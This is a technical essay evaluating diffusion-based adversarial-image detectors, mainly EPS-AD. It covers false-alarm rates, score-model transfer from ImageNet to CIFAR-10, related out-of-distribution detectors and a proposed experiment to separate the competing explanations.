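Lorenz and colleagues also report error rates at a threshold, which AUROC does not include. Against AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet, their detector has an AUROC of 0.9963, but it rejects 6.0% of natural images while detecting 97.5% of attacks. Against PGD, also at 4/255, its AUROC is 0.9996 and it rejects only 0.3% of natural images.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can have different false alarm rates. Suppose a detector ranks ten of 500 natural images as more suspicious than every attacked image, and ranks all other pairs correctly. Its AUROC is 0.98, and any threshold that catches even one attack also rejects those ten, or 2% of the natural images. If its only errors are instead to rank ten of 500 attacked images as less suspicious than every natural image, the AUROC is again 0.98, but some threshold catches 98% of attacks with no false alarms. EPS-AD averages an AUROC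 of 0.9843 on ImageNet at 1/255, and the published figures do not show which case it is closer to.

How much a false-alarm rate matters depends on how rare attacks are. In the earlier example, one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector rejects 1% of natural images. If it detects 99% of attacks, only about 9% of its alarms are real. With the error rates that Lorenz and colleagues report for AutoAttack, about 1.6% would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

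A test with 500 natural images cannot establish a rate that low, since one false alarm is already 0.2%. Even if a detector rejects none of the 500, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, a detector that caught every attack would still raise about six false alarms for each real one. Most of EPS-AD's alarms could therefore be false in use, despite its perfect AUROCs on ImageNet. Testing it on, say, 50,000 natural images would settle the question for ordinary photographs, and would take roughly 33 hours on one graphics card at the speed measured on ImageNet.

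The batch test of Zhou and colleagues is designed to keep the false alarm rate within a chosen limit. They set the limit at 5%, and the test rejected 3.8% of batches of 50 natural CIFAR-10 images. It detects bursts of attacks better than occasional ones. It raised an alarm for every batch in which all 50 images were adversarial (PGD at 4/255), but for only 35% of batches in which ten were. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, about 95% of batches contain no adversarial images, and most of the rest contain just one.

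### Noise, compression and blur

The natural images in these tests are clean and come from the same dataset as the reference images. A real system also receives photographs that are poorly lit, slightly out of focus, or heavily compressed several times. Zhang and colleagues do not report how EPS-AD handles such images.

Random noise may cause some false alarms, because it lengthens the score in the Gaussian example just as an attack does, and the density test in PixelDefend also reacted to harmless noise. The kernel in EPS-AD was trained on natural and attacked images but not on noisy ones, so its training did not penalize treating all noise as an attack. KD, LID and MD were also trained on noisy images. However, the score at 1/255 was higher for BIM than for PGD, which suggests that the kernel may respond to more than the amount of noise.

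A researcher could distinguish the two possibilities by testing EPS-AD on control images with random perturbations. FGSM at 4/255 raises some pixel values by four steps and lowers the others by four. Choosing those directions at random gives a perturbation of exactly the same size that would rarely change the label. EPS-AD would be detecting noise if it rejected the controls as often as the attacked images, and something specific to attacks if it accepted most of them. Compression and blur need separate tests, because both remove fine detail and compression also adds artefacts.

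Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their batch test. Because it looks for any difference between incoming and reference images, harmless changes can trigger it. When they tested one such change, the two quantities the test measures still separated batches of changed images from batches of adversarial ones. That result concerns the classifier's features in whole batches, so it is weak evidence about the scores of single images.

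When attacks are rare, even an uncommon kind of harmless disturbance could cause most of the alarms, however well EPS-AD separates attacks from clean photographs.

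## Using an ImageNet score model on CIFAR-10 images

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues always used a score model trained on the dataset the test images came from. A defender with a new kind of image may not have such a model, and training one takes a lot of images and computing time. Downloading a model trained on ImageNet would be much easier. In the supplement to their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues report one experiment on whether an ImageNet model also works on CIFAR-10 images.

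### Results for twelve attacks

They used a score model trained on ImageNet to compute the EPSs of 500 natural CIFAR-10 images and 500 attacked ones made from different originals. The attacks targeted WideResNet-28-10, the CIFAR-10 classifier from the main experiments, with a budget of 2/255. For each attack, the table gives the AUROC of EPS-AD with each score model, S-N with the CIFAR-10 model, and the best of the three older detectors (KD, LID and MD).

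| Attack | Best older detector | S-N, CIFAR-10 model | EPS-AD, CIFAR-10 model | EPS-AD, ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.8871 (KD) | 0.9679 | 0.9972 | 0.9987 |
| FGSM | 0.9200 (MD) | 0.9902 | 0.9994 | 0.9961 |
| BIM | 0.8878 (LID) | 0.9268 | 0.9914 | 0.9890 |
| MIM | 0.8947 (MD) | 0.9676 | 0.9975 | 0.9964 |
| TIM | 0.9655 (MD) | 0.9603 | 0.9747 | 0.9906 |
| CW | 0.8968 (MD) | 0.9682 | 0.9975 | 0.9971 |
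| DI-MIM | 0.8153 (MD) | 0.9348 | 0.9942 | 0.9918 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 0.9128 (MD) | 0.9931 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 |
| FGSM-ℓ2 | 0.9211 (MD) | 0.9166 | 0.9976 | 0.9973 |
| BIM-ℓ2 | 0.8946 (MD) | 0.8564 | 0.9922 | 0.9896 |
| MM | 0.8843 (LID) | 0.9497 | 0.9727 | 0.9658 |
| AutoAttack | 0.8894 (LID) | 0.9595 | 0.9819 | 0.9782 |
| Average | 0.8975 | 0.9493 | 0.9913 | 0.9908 |

EPS-AD performs almost equally well on average with either score model. The ImageNet model does better on PGD and TIM and worse on the other ten attacks, usually by very little. EPS-AD with the ImageNet model beats S-N and the best older detector on every attack. It also beats EPS-N with the CIFAR-10 model (average 0.9810) on all attacks except FGSM and MM.

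The ImageNet model has a clear lead on only one attack, TIM. Over the other eleven, the CIFAR-10 model averages 0.9928 and the ImageNet model 0.9909, a slightly larger gap than when TIM is included.

### Which differences could be chance

With only 500 natural and 500 attacked images, a single image can noticeably change the AUROC. If the detector ranks one natural image as more suspicious than all 500 attacked ones, it gets 500 of the 250,000 natural-attacked pairs wrong, which lowers the AUROC by 0.002. Ten of the twelve gaps between the two score models are smaller than 0.004, the effect of two such images. The gap on MM equals the effect of between three and four such images, and the gap on TIM equals the effect of eight.

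By the usual approximation, an AUROC of 0.99 on samples of this size has a standard error of about 0.003. The difference between two such AUROCs, measured on separate images, has a standard error of about 0.0045. Only the gap on TIM, 0.0159, is more than twice its standard error (about 0.006). Among twelve comparisons, at least one gap that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The comparison is more precise if Zhang and colleagues used the same images for both score models, but they do not say whether they did.

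The ImageNet model's lower results on ten of twelve attacks are weaker evidence of a small but real loss than they would be if the attacks were independent trials. If they were independent, and each model were equally likely to do better on each attack, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But several of the attacks are variants of one another, and the same 500 natural images may appear in all twelve comparisons. If they do, one or two natural images with unusual scores under the ImageNet model would lower all twelve results.

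The experiment makes a large loss unlikely. If the ImageNet model's true AUROC were more than about 0.01 lower on average, a measured difference of 0.0005 would be surprising. But the CIFAR-10 model puts only 0.87% of pairs in the wrong order, so even a loss of 0.009 would double the number of errors. The results are compatible with a loss of that size and with no loss.

With the CIFAR-10 model, EPS-AD does worse on TIM (0.9747) than EPS-N (0.9878), which uses only the length of the same EPSs. The EPSs therefore contained information about the attack that the kernel did not use, so the ImageNet model's better result on TIM may come from a different kernel rather than better scores.

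### Image size and timesteps

Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment in a single paragraph. They do not say how they fed 32 by 32 pixel images to the score model, how many timesteps they averaged over, or whether they retrained the kernel. The instructions published with their code do not include these details either. The instructions list one score model and one trained kernel for each dataset, and contain no command for running CIFAR-10 images through the ImageNet model.

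The ImageNet model in the main experiments works at 256 by 256 pixels. Zhang and colleagues probably used the same model here, because they mention low-resolution diffusion models only as something to try later. They could have enlarged each CIFAR-10 image eightfold in both directions or given the model the original small image. The network accepts other sizes because it applies the same small filters at every position, and they ran it on ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels, for instance. The input size is uncertain even for the ordinary ImageNet tests, since the table of computing times gives it as 224 by 224 pixels in a column heading and 256 by 256 in the caption.

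The score model's task would differ in each case. Suppose that Zhang and colleagues enlarged the images by copying each pixel into an 8 by 8 block. The attacker's two-step change to a pixel is then repeated across all 64 pixels in its block. The defender's noise is still independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging over a block makes it eight times smaller. At timestep 20, this reduces the noise from 9.7 steps to about 1.2, which is less than the perturbation. That should make the perturbation easier to find. But the enlarged perturbation also varies slowly across the image, so the model may not distinguish it from the scene. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

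If the CIFAR-10 images were not enlarged, the perturbation would still change from one pixel to the next, as it does in an attacked ImageNet photograph. But a whole ship would fit in an area that normally contains a patch of water or a piece of hull. Good results would then suggest that how well the model handles fine detail does not depend much on object size.

The number of timesteps could also matter, because EPS-AD handled shrunken ImageNet photographs well with 50 timesteps but poorly with 20. Zhang and colleagues normally use 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, so either could apply to this experiment, which combines CIFAR-10 images with an ImageNet model. If they used 50, they kept the usual setting for the ImageNet model. If they tried several values and kept the best, they tuned the detector on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and a user with a new dataset might not have attacked images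 to tune on.

### Whether the kernel had already seen CIFAR-10

The kernel makes the biggest difference to what the experiment means. Zhang and colleagues could have used one of three kernels:

- **A new kernel**, trained on the EPSs that the ImageNet model gives for CIFAR-10 images. Success would mean that these EPSs contain enough information to detect attacks. But the detector as a whole would still have learned from 10,000 natural and 20,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images.
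- **The existing CIFAR-10 kernel**, trained on EPSs from the CIFAR-10 model. Success would mean that the two score models give such similar EPSs that one can replace the other without any retraining.
- **The existing ImageNet kernel**, trained on ImageNet photographs. Success would mean that the score model and the kernel both work on images that neither has seen, with CIFAR-10 supplying at most the natural reference images.

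Zhang and colleagues are least likely to have used the ImageNet kernel on CIFAR-10, because they leave training the kernel on "a general public dataset" to future work.

The image size affects which of the other two readings is more plausible. An enlarged image has an EPS with 196,608 entries, 64 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image at its normal size. A kernel network that ends in a fixed list of 300 features usually accepts only one input size, so the existing CIFAR-10 kernel would fit small images but not enlarged ones, unless Zhang and colleagues shrank the EPSs again. However, the published training commands give what seems to be a starting bandwidth of 15 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues had to adjust the kernel to each kind of EPS. A new kernel is therefore the most plausible reading, though nothing in the paper confirms it.

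If Zhang and colleagues did train a new kernel on CIFAR-10, that kernel may explain much of the detector's performance there. They report testing a kernel on raw pixels for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10. Nor did they replace the ImageNet model with something simpler, such as a filter that removes the smooth parts of an image and keeps the fine detail. If a kernel trained on CIFAR-10 did nearly as well with that filter, the results would provide little evidence about the ImageNet model in particular.

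### What a user could reuse

Someone who wants to detect adversarial examples in a new kind of image might be able to reuse the score model, the kernel, the threshold, or all of them, and these options would save very different amounts of work.

| Reused from ImageNet | Still needed from the new dataset |
|---|---|
| Score model | Natural and attacked images for training a kernel, a classifier to attack, reference images, and natural images for setting a threshold |
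| Score model and kernel | Reference images and natural images for setting a threshold |
| Score model, kernel, reference images and threshold | Nothing |

Zhang and colleagues trained their kernel on 10,000 natural images, so a hospital with 2,000 scans could not train one the same way. It might still have enough scans for a reference set and a threshold. If the experiment used a new kernel, its results support only the first row of the table, where the user avoids training a diffusion model but still has to do most of the other work.

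A threshold chosen on ImageNet needs separate testing on CIFAR-10, because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks CIFAR-10 images against each other. Suppose a user sets a threshold of 1.0 on the squared MMD because only 1% of natural ImageNet photographs exceed it. Natural CIFAR-10 images might have values between 1.2 and 1.3, and attacked ones between 1.4 and 1.5. The AUROC would be perfect, but the detector would reject every CIFAR-10 image, attacked or not.

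A detector's ranking of images can work on a new dataset even though its threshold still depends on images from that dataset. Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) give an example in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, which uses a small network and no diffusion model. They compute an energy for each image, the average size of the outputs in the network's last layer. They train the layers one after another to push the energies of natural and attacked images apart. The detector rejects any image whose energy is above a threshold, which is a chosen percentile of the energies of 200 natural images.

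According to Moitra and colleagues, a detector trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories, also detects attacks on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It needs about 200 images from the new dataset, far fewer than training a detector takes, but 200 is a small sample for controlling false alarms. If the threshold is meant to reject 1% of natural images, the two highest energies among the 200 determine it, and the true false-alarm rate could well be 0.5% or 2%.

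### Conditions that Zhang and colleagues did not test

Zhang and colleagues report no results for S-N or EPS-N with the ImageNet model. Either result would have been useful, because these detectors have no kernel to train. If EPS-N had reached about 0.98 with the ImageNet model, as it does with the CIFAR-10 model, training on attacked CIFAR-10 images could not have explained the score.

They did not test a CIFAR-10 score model on ImageNet photographs either. A model trained only on tiny images cannot learn what grain, fabric or leaves look like at full resolution, so successful transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 does not imply that the reverse would work.

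Detection scores at a budget of 2/255 are also so high that a difference between the two score models would be hard to see. Both versions of EPS-AD exceed 0.96 on every attack, and even S-N averages 0.95. A test at 1/255 would be harder and might reveal a difference, as it did between the detectors on ImageNet.

The two datasets are also fairly similar. Both consist of colour photographs of everyday objects and animals, including dogs, birds, frogs, ships and trucks, although CIFAR-10 images are much smaller. The experiment therefore does not show how an ImageNet model would handle X-rays, satellite images or scanned documents, for which a defender is much more likely to lack a suitable diffusion model. CIFAR-10 already has a suitable diffusion model, which is much faster than the ImageNet model.

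All twelve attacks target only the classifier. Zhang and colleagues do not report what happens when an attacker also tries to fool a detector that uses the ImageNet model.

### Related experiments up to 2026

No other group seems to have repeated this experiment as of October 2026. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* came closest by rerunning EPS-AD with the models that Zhang and colleagues had published. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, EPS-AD reached 0.9998 or 0.9999 on each of nine attacks. This supports the results for the CIFAR-10 score model, but the rerun did not test the ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 images.

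The same work also tests transfer in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet100, using its own detector, which has no score model. After training on CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.43 on ImageNet100, so it ranked natural photographs as more suspicious than attacked ones over half the time. Training on both datasets brought the AUROC back above 0.99 on all nine attacks.

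Another version was trained on ImageNet100 but used adversarial noise statistics from attacks on CIFAR-10, and it scored between 0.987 and 0.994. The noise statistics therefore worked across datasets. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* attributes the trained network's failure to do so to the difference in resolution. The kernel in EPS-AD could fail in the same way, because it is also a network trained on one dataset at one image size.

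Other researchers have used one diffusion model for several datasets, but to find unusual images rather than adversarial ones. In *Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models*, Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues (2025) look for anomalies in datasets the model has not seen, using the errors in its scores during denoising. *SCOPED* describes a detector for images that do not belong to a given dataset, which uses a single diffusion model trained once on a varied collection. Its measure combines the squared length of the score with the score's divergence, as does the quantity that Hoang and colleagues use for purification.

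*SCOPED* estimates how that measure is distributed over images that belong to the dataset and judges new images against that distribution, rather than against a fixed threshold. A user can therefore keep the diffusion model but still has to supply examples of normal images. Neither work shows that a perturbation of two steps per pixel could be detected in the same way, since an image from outside the dataset usually differs from normal images by far more than that.

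### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would keep the images fixed and change one part of the detector at a time. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports an audit of this kind for two detectors of generated images and a simple control. It uses a single set of images and varies the resolution, the strength of the added noise and the image compression separately.

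The test images for the ImageNet score model could come from the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images. Attacking half of them and leaving the rest unchanged would reduce the standard error of an AUROC near 0.99 from about 0.003 to 0.001. FGSM, BIM and TIM would probably be enough attacks, each at 1/255 and 2/255, with all pixel values rounded to whole numbers. A fourth set, with random changes of the same size, would control for harmless noise. Every version of the detector should receive the same images, so that differences in their results are not due to differences between samples.

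The EPSs, or something that takes their place, would come from four sources:

- the CIFAR-10 score model
- the ImageNet score model
- the same network as the ImageNet model, but with random weights and no training
- a simple filter that subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the image

The experiment would judge the EPSs from each source in four ways. The first uses only their length, as in EPS-N. The second uses a plain Gaussian kernel with 500 natural CIFAR-10 images as references. The third uses a deep kernel trained on ImageNet, and the fourth uses one trained on CIFAR-10. Both deep kernels are trained with the same source that supplies the test images' EPSs.

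| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The ImageNet model works with length alone or a plain kernel | The score model works on CIFAR-10 without training on attacked images |
| The ImageNet model needs a kernel trained on CIFAR-10, and the random network and the filter fail with such a kernel | The score model is useful on CIFAR-10, but the kernel has to be new |
| With a kernel trained on CIFAR-10, the random network or the filter does about as well as the ImageNet model | The trained kernel does most of the work |
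| The ImageNet model works with a kernel trained on ImageNet | The score model and the kernel can both be reused |

The researchers would run the test once with enlarged images and once with images at their original size. A kernel trained on full-size ImageNet photographs would fit only the enlarged images, so the original-size test would require another kernel, trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Varying the number of timesteps requires no extra score calculations, because calculating an EPS over 50 timesteps already includes the first 20 scores, and the program can save their average at that point.

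The ImageNet model took 2.4 seconds per image on ImageNet. At that speed, it would need about 30 hours on one graphics card for the 45,000 enlarged test images and another 20 hours for the 30,000 images that train a CIFAR-10 kernel. The random network would take just as long. The images at original size and the filter would add comparatively little time.

The researchers would test the threshold separately. They would choose it so that the detector rejects 1% of natural ImageNet photographs, then count how many of the 5,000 natural CIFAR-10 images the detector rejects. If the count is about 50, or 1%, the threshold works on both datasets. If it is much higher or lower, they could reset the threshold using 100, 200 and 500 natural CIFAR-10 images to find out how many a user needs.

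CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain similar subjects, so researchers should then repeat the comparison on chest X-rays or satellite images. They would also have to train a diffusion model on those images to compare with the ImageNet model.

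## Why a score model may carry over to other images, and when it may not

EPS-AD detected attacked CIFAR-10 images about equally well with a score model trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10. This is surprising, because researchers also use score models to tell datasets apart. In *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) trained a score model on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Using only the lengths of its scores, they separated house numbers from TinyImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 1.000. The scores of an ImageNet model might likewise mark every CIFAR-10 image as out-of-distribution, whether or not it had been attacked.

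These findings are compatible. Detecting attacks on CIFAR-10 requires the EPSs of attacked CIFAR-10 images to differ from those of natural CIFAR-10 images. It does not matter if both differ from the EPSs of ImageNet photographs.

### A shift that all the images share

Suppose an ImageNet model gives natural ImageNet photographs EPSs near (0, 0), with lengths of about 1. A user of EPS-N therefore rejects any image whose EPS is longer than 3. The same model gives three natural CIFAR-10 images EPSs of (7, 1), (7, −1) and (8, 0), all shifted by at least 7 in the first entry. The table compares two more CIFAR-10 images with these three references, using a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1.

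| Test image | EPS | Length | Distance from the average reference | Average similarity to the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | (7, 0) | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Attacked | (5, 2) | 5.4 | 3.1 | 0.03 |

The threshold of 3 rejects both images. Raising it does not help, because the natural image has the longer EPS. Both comparisons with the references, in the last two columns, separate the images easily.

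A Gaussian kernel depends only on the difference between two EPSs, so a shift shared by both cancels exactly. The deep kernel in EPS-AD isn't guaranteed to cancel the shift, because its network processes each EPS separately, and a shifted EPS may be unlike anything in its training data. Training the kernel on CIFAR-10 EPSs from the ImageNet model would avoid this problem.

The references have to come from CIFAR-10 too. ImageNet references would lie near (0, 0), closer to the attacked image than to the unaltered one, so the attacked image would seem more natural. Zhang and colleagues do not say which dataset the references came from in their transfer experiment.

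Kozyra and Reinert correct for an inaccurate score model in a similar way, by subtracting the detector's average output on held-out training images from its output on each test image. The corrected output averages zero on natural images, however inaccurate the score model is. Some error remains for images from a different distribution, and its size depends on how the errors in the score relate to the classifier's gradient and to the difference between the distributions.

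Reference images also cancel only the part of a shift that all natural images share. Suppose an attack raises some measurement by 2, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 across natural images. The AUROC is then 0.92, whatever the measurement's average. If a score model trained on other images raises the standard deviation to 4 and the attack still adds 2, the AUROC drops to 0.64, and no choice of reference images can restore it.

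Transfer therefore succeeds only if the ImageNet model responds to the perturbation in a CIFAR-10 image and its responses to natural CIFAR-10 images do not vary too much.

### Low noise and local structure

The most plausible reason the model could meet both conditions is that EPS-AD uses only low noise levels. A score model has to estimate how much of each pixel value is noise, and when the noise is weak, the surrounding pixels usually provide enough information. For example, in a 5-by-5-pixel patch of clear sky at timestep 20, the noise is 9.7 steps out of 255. Averaging the 25 values reduces the random error to about 1.9 steps, so it makes little difference whether the rest of the picture shows an aircraft or a bird.

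At timestep 500, the noise is 122 brightness steps and the image keeps only 28% of its contrast, so the noise is equivalent to about 437 steps in the original image. Averaging the same patch would leave an error of 87 steps, and averaging an evenly coloured area as large as a whole CIFAR-10 image would still leave an error of 14. The model therefore has to fill in the missing information from what it has learned about typical pictures. At timestep 1,000, its best estimate of the clean image is close to the average of its training images, which for a model trained on portraits would be a blurred face.

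EPS-AD stops at timestep 50 or earlier, and at timestep 50 the error for the patch of sky is only about 4.4 steps. Edges, smooth areas and textures occur in nearly all photographs, so a model that can remove weak noise from ImageNet photographs should be able to do much the same for CIFAR-10 images.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this explanation. The researchers trained denoising networks on sets of between one and 100,000 face photographs, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. With 100,000 photographs, the networks removed noise equally well from new faces and training faces at every noise level. Two networks trained on separate sets of this size also generated nearly identical images from the same starting noise, so they had learned almost the same score.

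With only 1,000 training photographs, performance on new faces had already improved at low noise levels. This fits the local explanation, because even a small collection contains many patches. One 80 by 80 photograph has 5,776 overlapping patches of 5 by 5 pixels, so 1,000 photographs have almost six million. But both training sets came from the same collection of faces, so the experiment shows only that the score does not depend on which faces the network was trained on. This is a much weaker result than transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10.

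Kadkhodaie and colleagues also examined how the networks remove noise. Near a given noisy image, a network in effect splits the image into patterns and keeps a fraction λ of each. The patterns are waves that run along the edges in the image and across its smooth areas, so they depend on the image itself. For a fixed set of patterns, the best fraction to keep is

λ = c² / (c² + σ²)

where c is the strength of the pattern in the clean image and σ is the strength of the noise. With noise of 10 steps, the network should keep 94% of a pattern with strength 40 but only 4% of one with strength 2.

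Whatever the network removes goes into the score. If an attacker adds an amount δ of a pattern, that part of the score changes by

−(1 − λ) × δ / σ²

About 96% of a perturbation along the weak pattern would therefore count as noise, compared with 6% along the strong one. Natural images hardly vary along the weak patterns, which correspond to the narrow directions in the earlier Gaussian example. If an ImageNet model can find the edges and smooth areas in a CIFAR-10 image, it should also separate the weak patterns from the strong ones, and the perturbation should show up in the score.

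Two further experiments suggest that some of this behaviour comes from the design of the network rather than the training images. In the first, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 pictures of disks that differed only in position, size and brightness. At low noise, the best denoiser would keep five patterns, one for each way a disk can change. The network kept these five but also kept waves along the disk's edge and in the background, which made it worse at removing noise. In the second, they rearranged the pixels of every face image in the same way, so that neighbouring pixels were no longer related. A network trained on these scrambled faces performed much worse than one trained on the originals. Networks of this type are thus suited to images whose neighbouring pixels are related, whatever the images show.

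According to *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025), image generators that compute scores from local regions have worked well in practice. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for wave-like patterns in convolutional diffusion models, but not in diffusion transformers. Zhang and colleagues used convolutional models for both datasets, so their results may not apply to diffusion transformers.

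It is also unclear how much of the locality comes from the images. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) lists a 2025 paper by Lukoianov and colleagues whose title attributes locality to the statistics of the data. If that is right, a score model should transfer best between datasets with similar fine detail, and a model trained on photographs may do poorly on X-rays even with a suitable network.

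These experiments make transfer at low noise plausible, but none of them involved adversarial images, so they do not show that a score model trained on a different dataset can detect a change of two steps per pixel.

### What score models pick up when they tell datasets apart

Out-of-distribution detection means finding images that do not belong to a given dataset. It partly tests the local explanation, because it shows which differences between images affect the score and at which noise levels.

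Mahmood and colleagues trained a score model on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They measured score lengths for new clothing pictures, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. At the lowest noise level, the CIFAR-10 images had long scores, but the digits had about the same lengths as the clothing. Combining the lengths from ten noise levels separated the three datasets better.

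The digits and the clothing differ in content, but both are grey shapes on a black background, with smooth areas and clear edges. Colour photographs have other kinds of fine detail. So at low noise, the score seems to depend more on local structure than on subject matter, as transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 would require. But this is only one comparison, and CIFAR-10 images may also differ from full-size photographs in their fine detail.

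Mahmood and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to explain why higher noise levels help. Most of the data lie around 10, and a small cluster lies around 50. With weak noise, points in the small cluster have scores close to zero because they are at a local peak of the density. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 is still too weak to connect the two groups. With a standard deviation of 20, the score in the small cluster is directed towards the main group, and its length shows that the points are unusual.

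An attacked image lies very close to the natural image it came from, so a detector may find it at noise levels too low to reveal that a photo of a house number does not belong in CIFAR-10. The score lengths that separate whole datasets may partly come from noise levels that EPS-AD never uses.

The detector represents each image by its ten score lengths and learns which combinations are normal for the training data. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) extends the detector to patches to mark the unusual part of an image. A patch-based version might work for adversarial changes confined to a few places, some of which EPS-AD misses, but this one was designed to find anomalies other than attacks.

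Mahmood and colleagues need a new score model for each dataset. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, tried to use one model for all of them. Their method, DiffPath, works as follows:

1. Convert an image into noise in ten steps with DDIM, the procedure that Lorenz and colleagues also used.
2. At each step, record the noise that the model predicts and how quickly the prediction changes.
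3. Add up the entries of both, then their squares and their cubes, which gives six numbers for the whole image.
4. Do the same for training images from the dataset that counts as normal, and estimate how their six numbers are distributed.
5. Reject a new image if its six numbers are improbable under that distribution.

The fourth step uses natural images from the target dataset as references, as EPS-AD does. The score model can then be trained on a different dataset, and DiffPath needs no attacked or foreign images for training.

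Heng and colleagues tested models trained on four datasets and a network with random weights. The table shows how well each distinguishes CIFAR-10 from house numbers (SVHN), celebrity faces (CelebA), CIFAR-100 and a collection of textures. The last column averages twelve tests, including those with SVHN or CelebA as the normal dataset.

| Training data of the score model | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Textures | All twelve tests |
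|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.484 | 0.604 | 0.870 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.502 | 0.580 | 0.841 | 0.850 |
| CelebA | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 | 0.923 | 0.931 |
| SVHN | 0.742 | 0.482 | 0.579 | 0.872 | 0.838 |
| None (random weights) | 0.338 | 0.426 | 0.538 | 0.310 | 0.501 |

The ImageNet model is slightly worse than the CIFAR-10 model on three of the four CIFAR-10 tests and equally good on average over all twelve tests. So its outputs on natural CIFAR-10 images are regular enough to serve as a reference, even though it wasn't trained on any of these images. The random network performs at chance on average, so what a model learns from one dataset is useful on another.

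This makes it more likely that the ImageNet model contributed to the result of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but does not prove it. DiffPath reduces the scores to six numbers, whereas a deep kernel trained on attacked images might find useful patterns even in a random network's output.

Every model scores low on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different categories, but both consist of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. When Heng and colleagues reran the detector of Mahmood and colleagues, it also reached only 0.615 on this pair, compared with 0.957 on SVHN. A change of subject matter alone hardly affects these measurements. That would be an advantage in a detector of adversarial images, which should not flag a photograph because it shows an unfamiliar animal.

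Another test shows why a detector should use more than the length of the score. Heng and colleagues made negatives of CIFAR-10 images by reversing the sign of every pixel value. A version of DiffPath that uses only the length of the change in predicted noise could not distinguish the negatives from the originals (0.500). The six numbers separated them almost perfectly (0.994). Reversing an image leaves the length nearly unchanged but reverses the signs, which the first and third powers preserve. EPS-AD retains much more information than six numbers, and this may also help it on unfamiliar images.

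As with the anomaly detectors in the previous section, these results do not show that an ImageNet model would respond to changes as small as those made by an attack.

### A small detector moved from TinyImageNet

Moitra and colleagues tested transfer with actual attacks, using their detector without a diffusion model. They trained it on natural TinyImageNet images and on PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. They then used it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, setting the threshold to reject 5% of 200 natural images from each new dataset.

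They chart the AUROCs for this transfer and describe those for CIFAR-100 as similar to the results of detectors trained on CIFAR-100 itself, which were as follows.

| Input | AUROC of detectors trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | 0.96–0.98 |
| PGD, Euclidean version | 0.83–0.98 |
| CW, AutoAttack and two related attacks | 0.74–0.79 |
| Random Gaussian noise | 0.98 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with those for EPS-AD. Moitra and colleagues report an AUROC that changes with the threshold, whereas an ordinary AUROC is calculated across all thresholds. They seem to have calculated theirs from the final decisions to accept or reject. A detector that catches every attack and rejects 5% of natural images would then get (1 + 0.95)/2, or about 0.98, which is also the highest value in the table. At the same rejection rate, a value of 0.79 would mean that the detector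 catches about 63% of attacks.

By that measure, the detector transfers well for simple gradient-based attacks but misses over a third of the AutoAttack images. EPS-AD with the ImageNet score model reached 0.9782 on AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255, though its kernel may have been trained on CIFAR-10. Moitra and colleagues ran a harder test by reusing a trained detector and changing only the threshold.

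The detector has only three layers and about 5,900 parameters. If its filters have the common size of 3 by 3 pixels, each output in the last layer depends on an area of just 7 by 7 pixels. A network this small can hardly learn what ships or frogs look like, so its success supports the idea that transfer depends on local structure. Its success also shows that a detector can transfer without a diffusion model. The detector's energy is an average over the whole image, so it handles a change of image size more easily than a network that requires a fixed input size.

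But the detector rejects random noise as reliably as it rejects the simple attacks. The transfer may therefore reflect a general ability to detect noise, in which case a user with grainy photographs would get many false alarms. The same could be true of EPS-AD with an ImageNet model.

### Where transfer breaks down

Resizing causes the clearest failure. The ImageNet model that Heng and colleagues used takes 64 by 64 pixel images, so they had to enlarge CIFAR-10 images and shrink the larger CelebA photographs. Enlarging blurs an image but shrinking does not, so the detector could separate the datasets by their blur.

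To remove this clue, Heng and colleagues shrank the larger images to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged both sets in the same way. The normal dataset comes first in each row below.

| Test | Different resizing | Same resizing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 and textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| SVHN and CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |

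An almost perfect result for CIFAR-10 and CelebA fell to chance level. In that test, the ImageNet model had responded to how the images were prepared rather than to their content.

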